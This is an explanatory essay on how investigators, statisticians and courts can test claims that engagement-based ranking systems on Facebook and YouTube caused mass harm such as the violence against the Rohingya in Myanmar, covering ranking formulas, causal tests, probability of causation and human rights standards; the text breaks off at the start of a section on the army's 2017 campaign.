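# Establishing whether algorithmic systems caused mass harm

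## The claims, the systems and the chain from ranking to violence

Facebook, YouTube, X and TikTok hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look through, so they use software called ranking systems to score items for each user and decide which to show, in what order, and what to recommend next. Human rights investigators, journalists and plaintiffs have accused some of these systems of causing mass harm, including ethnic violence, and AI chatbots and agents now face similar accusations. Testing such an accusation requires some knowledge of what the software does and a list of the separate conditions that must all be met before it can count among the causes of a massacre.

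### Two accusations

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in the west of the country. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook was by then almost synonymous with the internet in Myanmar and carried a great deal of anti-Rohingya hatred. According to Fortune (2022), its owner, now called Meta, for years presented it as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) rejected that account. Amnesty argued, largely from leaked internal documents, that Facebook's ranking and recommendation software promoted incitement because incitement drew engagement (clicks, likes, comments, shares), and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to what the Rohingya suffered. An earlier United Nations mission had called the role of social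 media significant but had no information about how the algorithms worked.

The accusation against YouTube dates from March 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that left-wing searches on the site led to left-wing conspiracy theories and conservative searches to conservative ones. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had reached similar conclusions. The theory is that YouTube wants people to keep watching and more extreme videos hold them longer, so the recommender gradually leads them toward conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda. Critics call the result radicalization, which here means that viewers move toward extreme beliefs. Tufekci examined what YouTube offered viewers but not what they came to believe.

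In Myanmar, the atrocity is well documented, and the dispute is over what ranking contributed to it. The YouTube dispute is about an earlier step in the chain, whether the recommendations lead where critics say they do.

### How a ranking system chooses

Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the basic logic is much the same on every large platform, and not hard to follow. A first, rough step cuts the millions of available items down to a manageable set of candidates. A model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. In effect it asks how similar users engaged with similar posts, and the main raw material for the answer is the record of past behavior. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the results, and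 sorts the candidates by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

X, formerly Twitter, has released enough of its code for outsiders to check this description. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backward from the finished feed. They found that the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and ranks them by the weighted sum after adjusting it with further multipliers. With the default settings in the code, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps only 56 percent of its score. The documentation that X (2026) published with a newer version gives the same formula and adds that some weights are negative, so a post's score falls if the model predicts that the user will block, mute or report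 the author.

Machine learning produces the probabilities, but companies choose the weights and change them. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan presumes that the aim was to find posts that might go viral and push them further. The company later realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports a similar revision at X, where the weight on a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in the figures that the company published in August 2026. YouTube's main target is instead the time that a user is expected to spend watching.

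A small example shows how a weight can affect ranking. The two posts come from *Doe v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a lawsuit that Rohingya refugees brought in the United States. To illustrate the plaintiffs' theory, the appeals court imagined one user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The probabilities are invented. A like has a weight of 1, and the reshare weight is set to each of Facebook's two values in turn.

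| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshare weight 30 | Score with reshare weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.0075 ≈ 0.21 |
| Conspiracy story | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 | 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 |

The conspiracy story ranks first with the higher reshare weight, at nearly twice the recipe's score, and second with the lower one. The order flips at a weight of 8, although the posts and the users' tastes stay the same. The software can have this effect without any built-in preference about the Rohingya. The plaintiffs did not allege such a preference; they argued that Facebook promoted whatever provoked people, everywhere.

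An example with two posts doesn't show that a company can clean up a whole feed by adjusting one number. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and compared the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources. Putting X's 2026 weights into this simulation barely changed the order of posts (a rank correlation of 0.995) and made no statistically significant difference to the gap between the two kinds of source. They then tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three quarters of them widened the gap. They attribute this to adding reactions together in a single score, which lets one kind make up for another, so a post that provokes many quick reshares can rank high with hardly any replies. The simulation cannot show what X's users actually saw, but it suggests that "the algorithm did it" is too vague to test until someone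 specifies which part of the algorithm they mean and what the alternative would have been.

Besides adding up engagement, real systems spread the feed across authors and topics and push down posts that a classifier marks as spam or clickbait. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes an earlier analysis: "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement."

### Amplification needs a baseline

Amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives an item compared with a stated alternative. People often leave out the alternative, but without it the word means very little, because any recommender gives some speech more exposure than other speech.

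If the user posted the conspiracy story an hour before the recipe, a newest-first feed would put the recipe on top. The system with the reshare weight of 30 therefore amplifies the conspiracy story relative to that feed, and the system with the weight of 1.5 does not. The result might be different again if the baseline were a Facebook with no reshare button. Narayanan points out that a newest-first feed is itself an algorithm and tends to favor accounts that already have large audiences. Posts can also go viral without ranking. Twitter had almost none before 2016, and posts spread there because users passed them on.

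A post's position in one person's feed is also a poor guide to its total reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10 percent reduction made little difference, but a 20 percent reduction cut the post's reach to a tenth. The exact numbers depend on the model, but a small change in ranking may have almost no effect or a large one, which complicates both claims that ranking caused harm and claims that it didn't.

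### Four links

Suppose a researcher has shown that a ranking system amplified hateful posts, against a sensible baseline. That is the beginning of a case for mass harm. The whole case has four links:

1. Exposure: the system changes what people see.
2. Influence: what they see changes their beliefs, their sense of what others will accept, or their ability to coordinate.
3. Conduct: those changes alter what people do.
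4. Scale: the acts add up to harm to many people.

The chain from ranking to violence can break at any step. A viewer can ignore a recommended extremist video, watch it and find it ridiculous, or come to agree with it but never act on that belief.

Posts can influence readers without persuading them. Amnesty argues that viral posts made hatred of the Rohingya look universal on Burmese-language Facebook. A reader whose own opinion never changed might still have concluded that the neighbors would approve of an attack, or would not object to one. Coordination requires even less change in belief, because a rumor that names a date and a place can bring out people who were already hostile.

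The Myanmar claim is most open to doubt on conduct, because soldiers carried out much of the violence. In *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, Rio (2020) concedes that it is difficult to tie the events of 2017 to individual pieces of Facebook content. Rio argues that years of propaganda on the platform helped create an enabling environment, citing as evidence the public's overwhelming support for the military's use of force. A sceptic can accept all of that and still ask whether the army would have held back had the public been less hostile. Data about news feeds cannot answer that question, which depends on how the generals made their decisions.

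For YouTube, the difficulty is more often that an effect too rare for a study to detect can still harm many people. If a recommender moved one viewer in a million to violence, a study of ten thousand viewers would almost certainly find nothing, yet a thousand people in an audience of a billion would become violent. Some harms also reach everyone at once. Narayanan notes that if ranking damages a country's politics, it affects all users and people who have never opened the app, so a company that compares users on two versions of its feed may see no difference between them.

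The chain also loops back on itself, because people learn from engagement what to post. The *Doe* plaintiffs call likes, comments and notifications "social rewards". The author of the conspiracy story sees it take off and writes another, and the recipes stop. Narayanan cites research finding that American politicians grew less civil on Twitter as incivility won them attention, and quotes a former Fox News social media producer who recalled posting divisive material to draw comments. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook released stickers that users in Myanmar could post in reply to hateful posts, with messages such as "Think before you share." Matt Schissler, an activist involved in the campaign, said that the software counted the stickers as engagement and so made the hateful posts more popular. This is one participant's observation, not a measurement, but it fits the way the formula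 works.

An experiment that reorders today's posts for a few thousand people takes the supply of posts as given. If years of ranking have encouraged people to write angrier posts, the experiment will miss that part of ranking's effect.

### Platform, ranking, moderation and propagandists

The claim that Facebook caused the violence in Myanmar can mean at least four things, each of which calls for a different comparison. The first is that the platform's presence contributed. Cheap phones and mobile data brought millions of people in Myanmar onto Facebook within a few years, and the comparison is with a Myanmar where that did not happen. The second is that ranking posts by engagement contributed, and the comparison is with the same Facebook using a different feed. The third is that weak moderation contributed, and the comparison is with a company that employed enough Burmese speakers to remove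 incitement quickly. The fourth concerns the organized propaganda campaigns run by the military and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organization, and the comparison is with a Facebook that neither group used.

Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Rio reports that two chain messages circulated on Facebook Messenger in September 2017. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were planning a jihad on September 11, the other warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhist extremists on the same day, and both asked readers to forward them. Civil society groups believe that the military was behind them. The messages spread fear through Facebook's product, but they are almost no evidence about ranking, because users forwarded them by hand. The *Doe* plaintiffs listed the lack of a way to report posts in Burmese as a defect alongside "social rewards" and amplification, but a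 newest-first feed would have had the same defect.

In practice the four worked together. Rio describes accounts apparently linked to the military and Ma Ba Tha using clickbait headlines and asking for likes and shares, which makes sense if a ranking system rewards likes and shares. Where the spread of propaganda depended on both the content and the ranking, no one can divide the blame into percentages that add up to a hundred.

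The argument over YouTube involves the same confusion. CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) describes a report by the research institute Data & Society that stressed deliberate efforts to radicalize viewers. The essay excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* objects, as the title indicates, to blaming the algorithm alone. If extremist channels mostly reach people who went looking for them, a better recommender would leave those audiences largely unchanged.

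No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case investigations | Influence and conduct, in one episode | How much ranking added to the platform and the propaganda |
| Natural experiments, such as outages | Conduct and scale, with and without access | Ranking, since an outage removes the whole platform |
| Viewing records | Exposure, and how viewers arrived at a video | What they would have watched under another system |
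| Audits with automated accounts | Exposure, for a scripted user | How real people choose and respond |
| Randomized experiments | Exposure and influence, sometimes conduct | Rare violence, and effects that spread between users |
| Company records | Exposure, including the effects of past ranking changes | Whatever the company did not measure or release |
| Court proceedings | Any link, for particular plaintiffs | Causation, when a case ends on other grounds |

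## What it means to say a system caused mass harm

To say that a ranking system caused an attack is to say that the attack would not have happened without the system. Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For a given town and year, let Y(1) be the outcome with the system running and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 means a mob attacks a minority in the town and 0 means none does. The system caused an attack there if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. In a town that had the system, researchers can observe Y(1) but never Y(0), so they have to infer this counterfactual from other towns or other times. The unit is a town rather than a user because one resident's feed can affect what the neighbors do.

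### Compared with what

Working out what would have happened without a system requires deciding what would have taken its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates the problem with a defendant who negligently destroys a life preserver on a ship, after which a sailor drowns for lack of one. Whether the sailor would have lived but for the defendant's act depends on whether one imagines the life preserver hanging on its hook or destroyed by the heavy seas instead.

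The same choice arises with a platform. Suppose a region of 1,000 towns had 100 attacks in a year with the platform as it was, and that someone could rerun the year under each of four alternatives. The numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Attacks under the baseline | Difference from 100 | Claim that the difference supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 88 | 12 | The platform's presence caused 12 attacks |
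| Newest-first feed | 96 | 4 | Ranking by engagement caused 4 |
| Same ranking, lower weight on reshares | 97 | 3 | The high reshare weight caused 3 |
| Same feed, adequate moderation | 90 | 10 | Poor moderation caused 10 |

One person can blame the platform for 12 attacks and another can blame the algorithm for 4 without contradicting each other. The differences add up to 29, more than 12, because the same attack can appear in several rows. For example, if a post led to violence only because the software spread it and no moderator removed it, either a different feed or a better moderation team would have prevented that attack.

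The labels in the table do not fully define the baselines. A newest-first feed introduced a week before the violence is a different baseline from one in place from the start, because the old ranking has already shaped what people post. "No platform" could mean that people hear fewer rumors, or that they hear the same rumors on the radio or through another messaging app. "Adequate moderation" needs to be defined by a number of moderators and a response time.

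### But-for and contributing causes

The missing moderators in the last row are a but-for cause of 10 attacks, because those attacks would not have happened without that failure. But-for causation is the standard test of factual cause in Anglo-American law, and it fits a common intuition that whether someone's act made a difference matters for blame. The test gives strange results when there are more causes than the harm needed, a situation called overdetermination. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test, because neither was necessary.

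Hatred that spreads through several media can work like the fires. Suppose a mob riots once 100 people in a town have heard a rumor, and 60 people hear it on Facebook, another 60 in a sermon and another 60 from a leaflet. If any one of these sources were removed, the other two would still reach 120 people and the mob would still riot. By the but-for test, then, none of the three caused the riot.

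The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which handles such cases. A condition is a contributing cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm, and if that set would have been insufficient without it. Facebook and the sermon were together sufficient for the riot, and the sermon alone was not, so Facebook was a contributing cause even though the leaflet meant the riot would have happened without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test is a corollary of the NESS test that works only when there is no overdetermination, and that overdetermination is not rare.

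The order of events also matters. If a Facebook rumor is enough to start a riot on Monday, and a leaflet that would also have been enough arrives on Tuesday, only the rumor caused the riot.

Whether Facebook contributed to a military campaign that would have happened anyway depends on what the generals needed before they would attack. Suppose they had decided on a campaign, had the troops for it and did not care what the public thought. Those conditions were sufficient without Facebook, so it was not a contributing cause of the campaign. Now suppose instead that the generals wanted political cover, that either public enthusiasm or a militant attack would have provided it, and that they had both. Public enthusiasm then belonged to a sufficient set of conditions. If Facebook was necessary to that enthusiasm, it contributed to the campaign, although the campaign would have gone ahead without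 it. The two cases could leave identical records of posts and deaths, so an investigator would need orders, minutes or testimony from officers to tell them apart. In either case, Facebook might still be a but-for cause of something narrower, such as a village mob that joined the soldiers.

The NESS test determines whether something contributed to a harm, but not how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who is mortally stabbed by one attacker and less seriously wounded by another, and reports that courts have been inconsistent about whether the lesser wound counts as a cause of death. Lawyers often use phrases such as "substantial factor" or "material contribution" in such cases. Wright and Puppe call these "merely labels applied to an unexplained conclusion", and object that "substantial" mixes a factual question with a judgment about blame. The same objection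 applies to many statements about platforms. Saying that Facebook contributed substantially to an atrocity means that it contributed and that its contribution was big enough to matter, and the second claim requires a scale for measuring contributions.

Another way to save the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. Facebook may not have been necessary for a riot in the town, but it was very likely necessary for the specific riot that occurred, at that hour and with those people. The problem is that almost everything else that happened that day was necessary for that specific riot too. Wright and Puppe point out that a victim's hat becomes a cause of the injury if the description of the injury includes the fact that the victim was wearing it.

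### Whether it can and whether it did

In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, saying that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the suit to distinguish general causation, which is whether Lipitor can cause diabetes, from specific causation, which is whether it caused a particular woman's diabetes. The court decided that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, but left the question open for 80. In the two test cases, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish specific causation.

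Most statistical evidence addresses the general question. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) make this point about studies of disease in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges. Economists' studies of Facebook outages in Germany, for example, can help show whether a platform can increase ethnic violence, but they cannot settle the specific question of whether Facebook increased it in Myanmar in 2017. As with the doses in the Lipitor case, a finding about Facebook's feed under the old reshare weight may not hold under the new one.

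Specific causation can remain uncertain even when all the relevant events are known. Dawid and Musio imagine a patient, Juanita, who took Lipitor for three years and developed diabetes. Both facts are known, and the only open question is whether the drug caused the diabetes. They argue that counterfactuals are needed to answer that question, but not to predict what a drug will do to the next patient.

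With mass harm, unlike in Juanita's case, a system can have caused some of the attacks in a region even though nobody can say which ones.

### The probability of causation

For any one attack, the most that statistics can usually offer is a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that the cause was present and the event did occur. It is also called the probability of causation. In the notation above:

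probability of causation = P(Y(0) = 0, given that the system was present and an attack occurred)

Researchers estimate it from the relative risk, RR, which is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

With the platform, 100 of the 1,000 towns had an attack, a risk of 10 percent. Without it, 88 would have had one, a risk of 8.8 percent. RR is therefore 10 / 8.8, or about 1.14, and the probability of causation is 0.14 / 1.14, or about 12 percent. Of the 100 attacks, 88 would have happened anyway, so an attack picked at random has a 12 percent chance of being one of the 12 that would not have happened without the platform.

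If survivors in each town sued, and each group had to show that the platform more likely than not caused the attack on its town, every group would lose. Each could show only a 12 percent probability, even though the platform caused 12 of the attacks.

"More likely than not" means a probability above one half, and (RR − 1) / RR is above one half only when RR is above 2, so the system must more than double the risk. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) reports that a federal court in California required a doubling of risk in litigation over breast implants. In the example, the platform would have to raise the number of attacks from 88 to more than 176. If it raised them to 170, it would have caused 82 attacks, but the probability for each attack would be 48 percent and all the survivors would still lose. A platform that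 raised attacks from one to three would have caused only two, but the probability for each of the three would be 67 percent. The rule depends on the proportional increase in risk, which is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

One alternative is to pay every victim a fraction of full damages equal to the probability of causation. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) discusses a proposal of this kind by Hatch. Here all 100 groups would receive 12 percent of full damages, and the platform would pay the equivalent of 12 full awards, although 88 of the groups would be compensated for attacks that the platform may have had nothing to do with.

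The probability of causation is different from how dangerous the system is in an average town, though the two are easily confused. Tian and Pearl define a quantity for that danger, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a case with neither the cause nor the harm would have suffered the harm if the cause had been present. Without the platform, 912 towns would have stayed quiet. Adding it leads to attacks in 12 of them, or 1.3 percent. Most towns can have the platform without a riot, as one would expect if riots also require organizers, grievances and police who look away.

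### Where the 12 percent could be wrong

The calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that the places with and without the system are otherwise comparable. Nobody can rerun the year without Facebook, so a researcher might compare towns where many people use it with towns where few do. If the towns with few users had 50 attacks per thousand, RR would appear to be 2 and the probability of causation 50 percent. But if the towns with many users are larger and have a longer history of ethnic conflict, and would have had 88 attacks per thousand without Facebook, the true probability is still 12 percent. Tian and Pearl derive a correction for this error. It requires an estimate of how many attacks would occur without the exposure, either from an experiment or from a comparison that adjusts for the differences between towns.

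The formula also assumes that the system never prevents the harm. That is doubtful for a platform where people post warnings and appeals for calm as well as rumors. If the platform caused 20 attacks and prevented 8, the net increase is still 12, but the platform caused 20 of the 100 attacks that took place. If the system can prevent attacks, 12 percent is therefore only a lower bound on the share it caused.

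Zhang and colleagues give an example, adapted here to towns, in which the gap is much wider. In 100 towns of one type, the platform raises the number of attacks from 10 to 40. In 100 towns of another type, it lowers the number from 80 to 10. Overall, attacks fall from 90 to 50, an RR of 5/9, so the platform is protective on balance. But at least 30 of the 50 attacks would not have happened without it, so the probability of causation is at least 60 percent. A country-wide average can hide this pattern completely, and researchers can find it only if they know which characteristics to separate the towns by.

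So an RR below 2 does not show that the system probably had nothing to do with a particular attack. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, commenting on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, argues that the statistics give a minimum and that a court has to weigh them alongside the other evidence in the case. If the attackers met in a group that Facebook had recommended to them, the average for all towns is no longer the best estimate for theirs.

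Greenland and Robins argue that the formula can be wrong even without confounding or prevention. They consider soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, among whom 24 develop leukemia within 20 years when only 18 would have done so otherwise. The formula gives 6/24, or 25 percent. If the radiation caused mutations in six men and did not affect the others, 25 percent is right. But the radiation might instead have brought on every man's leukemia five years early. Without it, six of the men would have developed leukemia after the 20 years ended, and the other 18 would have developed it within the 20 years, but later than they did. In that case the radiation harmed all 24 men, and the true figure is 100 percent. Both explanations fit the same data, and a larger study would not help to choose between them.

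Greenland and Robins call the six men excess cases, and call everyone whose illness the radiation helped cause an etiologic case. The distinction resembles the one between but-for and contributing causes, with the but-for question limited to whether the harm occurred by a certain date. In the region of 1,000 towns, the platform might have caused 12 attacks and had no effect on the other 88. Or it might have made all 100 happen some months sooner, including 12 that would otherwise have happened after the year ended. Whether bringing an attack forward by three months is a serious harm depends on whether anything, such as an evacuation, would have happened in those months. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), Greenland complains that experts so often treat the formula as the probability of causation, without qualification, that the mistake has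 entered judicial precedents and legislation.

These percentages also aren't shares of blame. Greenland and Robins note that among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the fractions of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than one, because some cases required both exposures and count toward both fractions. The same is true of the fractions of violence attributable to propaganda and to the feed that spreads it. The fractions also vary by place. A gene that causes severe intellectual disability only in people who eat enough of a certain amino acid accounts for almost no disability in a population that eats little of it. Similarly, a feed might account for much of the violence in a country with armed militias and hardly any in a country without them.

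A more basic obstacle for Myanmar is that a relative risk requires many comparable cases, and the army's 2017 campaign happened only once. Researchers can count attacks by village or by month, but they cannot compare many similar armies in countries with and without Facebook to calculate the chance that the generals would have held back without it.

### Causation is not yet responsibility

Suppose two companies run identical software in identical regions, and each causes 12 attacks. Local activists warned one company for years, while the other had no way of knowing. The causal facts are the same, but hardly anyone would judge the companies alike. Wright and Puppe argue that lawyers should reserve causal language for the factual question and treat responsibility as a separate one. They note that the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence American courts, now does this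 by using the terms "factual causation" and "scope of liability".

A company's responsibility depends partly on whether it could foresee the harm, what it knew and when, and whether it could have prevented it. A company that could not have hired enough moderators who spoke the local language in time may still have caused the attacks by entering the country, but it makes less sense to blame it for bad moderation.

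The free acts of other people are harder to account for. Soldiers and mobs did the killing, and propagandists wrote many of the posts. In Anglo-American law, a later human act can break the causal chain between a defendant and a harm, even when the harm would not have happened without the defendant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later actor must, among other conditions, act voluntarily, with great culpability, and independently of any motive the defendant supplied. A soldier who burns a village on orders seems to act independently of any motive Facebook supplied. A man who posts incitement because likes and shares reward him is a less clear case, which is why the argument that ranking encouraged people to write such posts matters here.

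The choice of baseline can also affect responsibility. If a plaintiff compares the actual feed with a newest-first one, the complaint is about something the company did. Comparing it with a well-moderated feed makes the complaint about something the company failed to do, and common-law courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent harm. Exceptions include cases in which the defendant created the danger or had undertaken to protect people. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to emphasize amplification even where better moderation would have saved more lives.

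### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Human rights investigators commonly use another vocabulary, from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights described the principles as an attempt at the first global standard on human rights harm linked to business. They distinguish three kinds of business involvement in harm and attach different duties to each.

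| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Example for a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own activities bring about the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide remedy | The company bars an ethnic group from its service |
| Contribute | Its own activities add to a harm that others also bring about | Stop its contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help to provide remedy | Its ranking promotes incitement that other people write and act on |
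| Directly linked | It does not contribute, but a business relationship connects its products or services to the harm | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm; it has no duty to provide remedy itself | An advertiser spreads incitement through the service, and nothing the company did made matters worse |

Whether a company contributed to harm or was only linked to it therefore decides whether it should help to compensate victims. The principles are not binding law, and they set no relative risk or other numerical threshold for contributing. *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (Debevoise and Enodo, 2017) proposes workable definitions of the terms.

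Human rights investigators use "cause" more narrowly than statisticians do. An economist would say that the platform in the example caused 12 attacks, because 12 fewer would have happened without it, while a human rights investigator would say that it contributed to them, because other people carried them out. Amnesty's phrase "substantially contributed" is therefore a different claim from the economist's, not a weaker one, and Amnesty had not estimated a relative risk.

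The economist and the investigator could publish reports on the same region that seem to contradict each other. The economist writes that the platform increased attacks by 14 percent and that most of the violence would have occurred without it. The investigator writes that the company contributed to a campaign of ethnic violence and owes the victims a remedy. Both can accept that there were 100 attacks and that there would have been 88 without the platform. A second economist might compare the actual feed with a newest-first one, find a difference of four attacks that can't be distinguished from chance, and report that the algorithm had no detectable effect. That result would not contradict the investigator, who was comparing the platform with a better-moderated one.

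They disagree about the facts if they give different numbers for the same baseline. They may also disagree about the other 88 attacks. If the investigator believes the platform made those attacks happen sooner or made them deadlier, a count of the towns attacked by the end of the year cannot show who is right. Finding out would take dates, death tolls and evidence of how each attack began.

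## What investigators established about Facebook in Myanmar

The evidence on Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar comes from case investigations, apart from a few statistical studies. UN investigators, a consultancy hired by Facebook, Amnesty International and finally the International Court of Justice read posts, heard witnesses and worked out who had done what and in what order. They agree that the military and its allies used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya on a large scale. None of them measured how much of this material people saw because of Facebook's ranking algorithms.

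### Process tracing

To find out whether one event led to another, an investigator can work out what traces each step in between should have left, and then look for them. Political scientists call this process tracing, and they sort the traces by how much each could prove. Stephen Van Evera, who named the main types, used "hoop test" for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, a murderer must have been in town on the night of the murder. A suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but being in town proves little, because thousands of innocent people were there too. He used "smoking-gun test" for evidence that would strongly support a claim but may be missing even if the claim is true. Someone standing over the body with a smoking gun almost certainly did it, but a suspect without a gun may still be guilty, because most murderers get rid of the gun.

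Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

A reader might start out giving a 30 percent chance to the claim that Facebook's ranking contributed to attacks by civilians on Rohingya villages in 2017. The claim can be true only if anti-Rohingya posts reached many people before the attacks, so checking whether they did is a hoop test. A smoking gun might be server logs showing that Facebook's software recommended a group to several villagers, who then planned an attack in it. The chances in the table are invented.

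| What investigators find | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts reached many people | 0.99 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Hateful posts reached few people | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Logs of a recommended group that planned an attack | 0.10 | 0.001 | 98% |
| No such logs | 0.90 | 0.999 | 28% |

The hateful posts that investigators found are very weak evidence that Facebook's algorithms caused mass harm, because organized propagandists would probably have reached many people under any kind of feed. Investigators didn't find the logs, but outsiders had little chance of finding them, so their absence barely weakens the claim. If Facebook had opened its servers and investigators had searched them thoroughly, finding nothing would be stronger evidence that the algorithms weren't responsible.

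This method makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. A thousand hateful posts support the claim only slightly more than a hundred do, because both mostly confirm that the posts existed. Several of the inquiries also relied on one another. Amnesty quoted the UN Fact-Finding Mission, and the International Court of Justice weighed reports from that mission and from a second UN body. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent investigators would be.

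### What was on Facebook, and who put it there

The UN Human Rights Council set up the Fact-Finding Mission in 2017. Myanmar refused to let it in, so its staff interviewed 875 victims and witnesses elsewhere and checked their accounts against satellite images, documents and video. The mission's 2018 report called for criminal investigations of senior generals, including for genocide. The report discussed Facebook only briefly, calling the role of social media "significant" and describing the company's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective.

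The mission did not claim to have shown that posts caused the killings. As Amnesty International notes, it recommended that the extent to which posts had led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined." It also regretted that Facebook could not supply data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. News reports were often less careful. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that UN investigators had found that Facebook "played a key role in spreading hate speech that fueled the violence," which treats the link between hate speech and the violence as settled.

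The same article cites a 2018 Reuters investigation that found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on Facebook, including posts that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs. These examples show that moderators left such posts up, but not how much of what people in Myanmar read was hate speech or who was behind it.

In 2024 the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that gathers evidence for courts, published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages that it had tied to the military. Some presented themselves as entertainment or news pages with no connection to the military. The investigators linked the pages through shared administrators and identical posts, which sometimes appeared within minutes of each other. They counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the network between July and December 2017, about 57 a day.

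This is strong evidence of a coordinated campaign. An ordinary nationalist might repeat a slogan from an army page, but would not run both that page and one about celebrities. It is weaker evidence about what caused the violence, because of the dates. The army's main operation began on August 25, after a militant group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and military posts. Only 55 of the 184 days from July to December came before that. Posts from October may have kept soldiers and civilians hostile or made the killing look justified, but they cannot have helped to start it. A count of items also doesn't show how many people saw each one.

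A similar problem affects the researcher Raymond Serrato's analysis of 15,000 posts from a Facebook group with 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha. Activity rose sharply on August 24 and 25, with a 200 percent increase in interactions. The obvious explanation is that the militants' attacks angered people, who went online to talk about them. Facebook's software may then have shown the angriest posts to more people, since it treated interactions as a sign of interest, but the spike would be expected either way.

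### Mandalay, July 2014

The clearest link between a Facebook post and violence in Myanmar is in the Mandalay riot of July 2014, a smaller event than the violence of 2017. At the start of that month, a rumor spread that two Muslim men who owned a tea shop in the city had raped a Buddhist employee. Wirathu, a monk known across the country for preaching against Muslims, shared a blog's account of the accusation on Facebook, along with the name of the shop. A crowd gathered there, and one Buddhist and one Muslim died in the rioting that followed. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook, and Amnesty interprets the block as recognition that the platform helped set off the riot.

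This case is unusually good evidence of a post's effect. The accusation was false, so the crowd cannot have been reacting to a crime its members had learned about elsewhere. The post named a particular business, and the crowd went there soon afterward. Together, these details are hard to explain if the post had not brought people out.

The block on Facebook is weaker evidence because officials also imposed a curfew, and nobody can tell which of the two calmed the city. Officials also had an incentive to blame an American website rather than the police.

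The Mandalay riot is therefore close to proof that a rumor on Facebook can set off a riot in Myanmar, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of ranking. Wirathu had a large following of his own. Cheap SIM cards did not go on sale in Myanmar until later that summer, so many people in the crowd had probably only heard about the post from someone who had seen it. To show that Facebook's ranking contributed, an investigator would have to know how the post reached its first few thousand readers, and no inquiry has published that.

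After the riot, Meta could no longer say that it had no reason to expect violence. Activists from Myanmar also warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, some of them in person at its California headquarters. According to Amnesty, they told it explicitly that it risked contributing to a genocide. These warnings are strong evidence of what Meta knew, which bears on its responsibility, but only modest evidence that Facebook caused the violence that followed.

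### From hatred to the army's campaign

Facebook posts are harder to link to the army's conduct in 2017 than to a riot, because a crowd has to believe something before it riots, while soldiers can act on orders.

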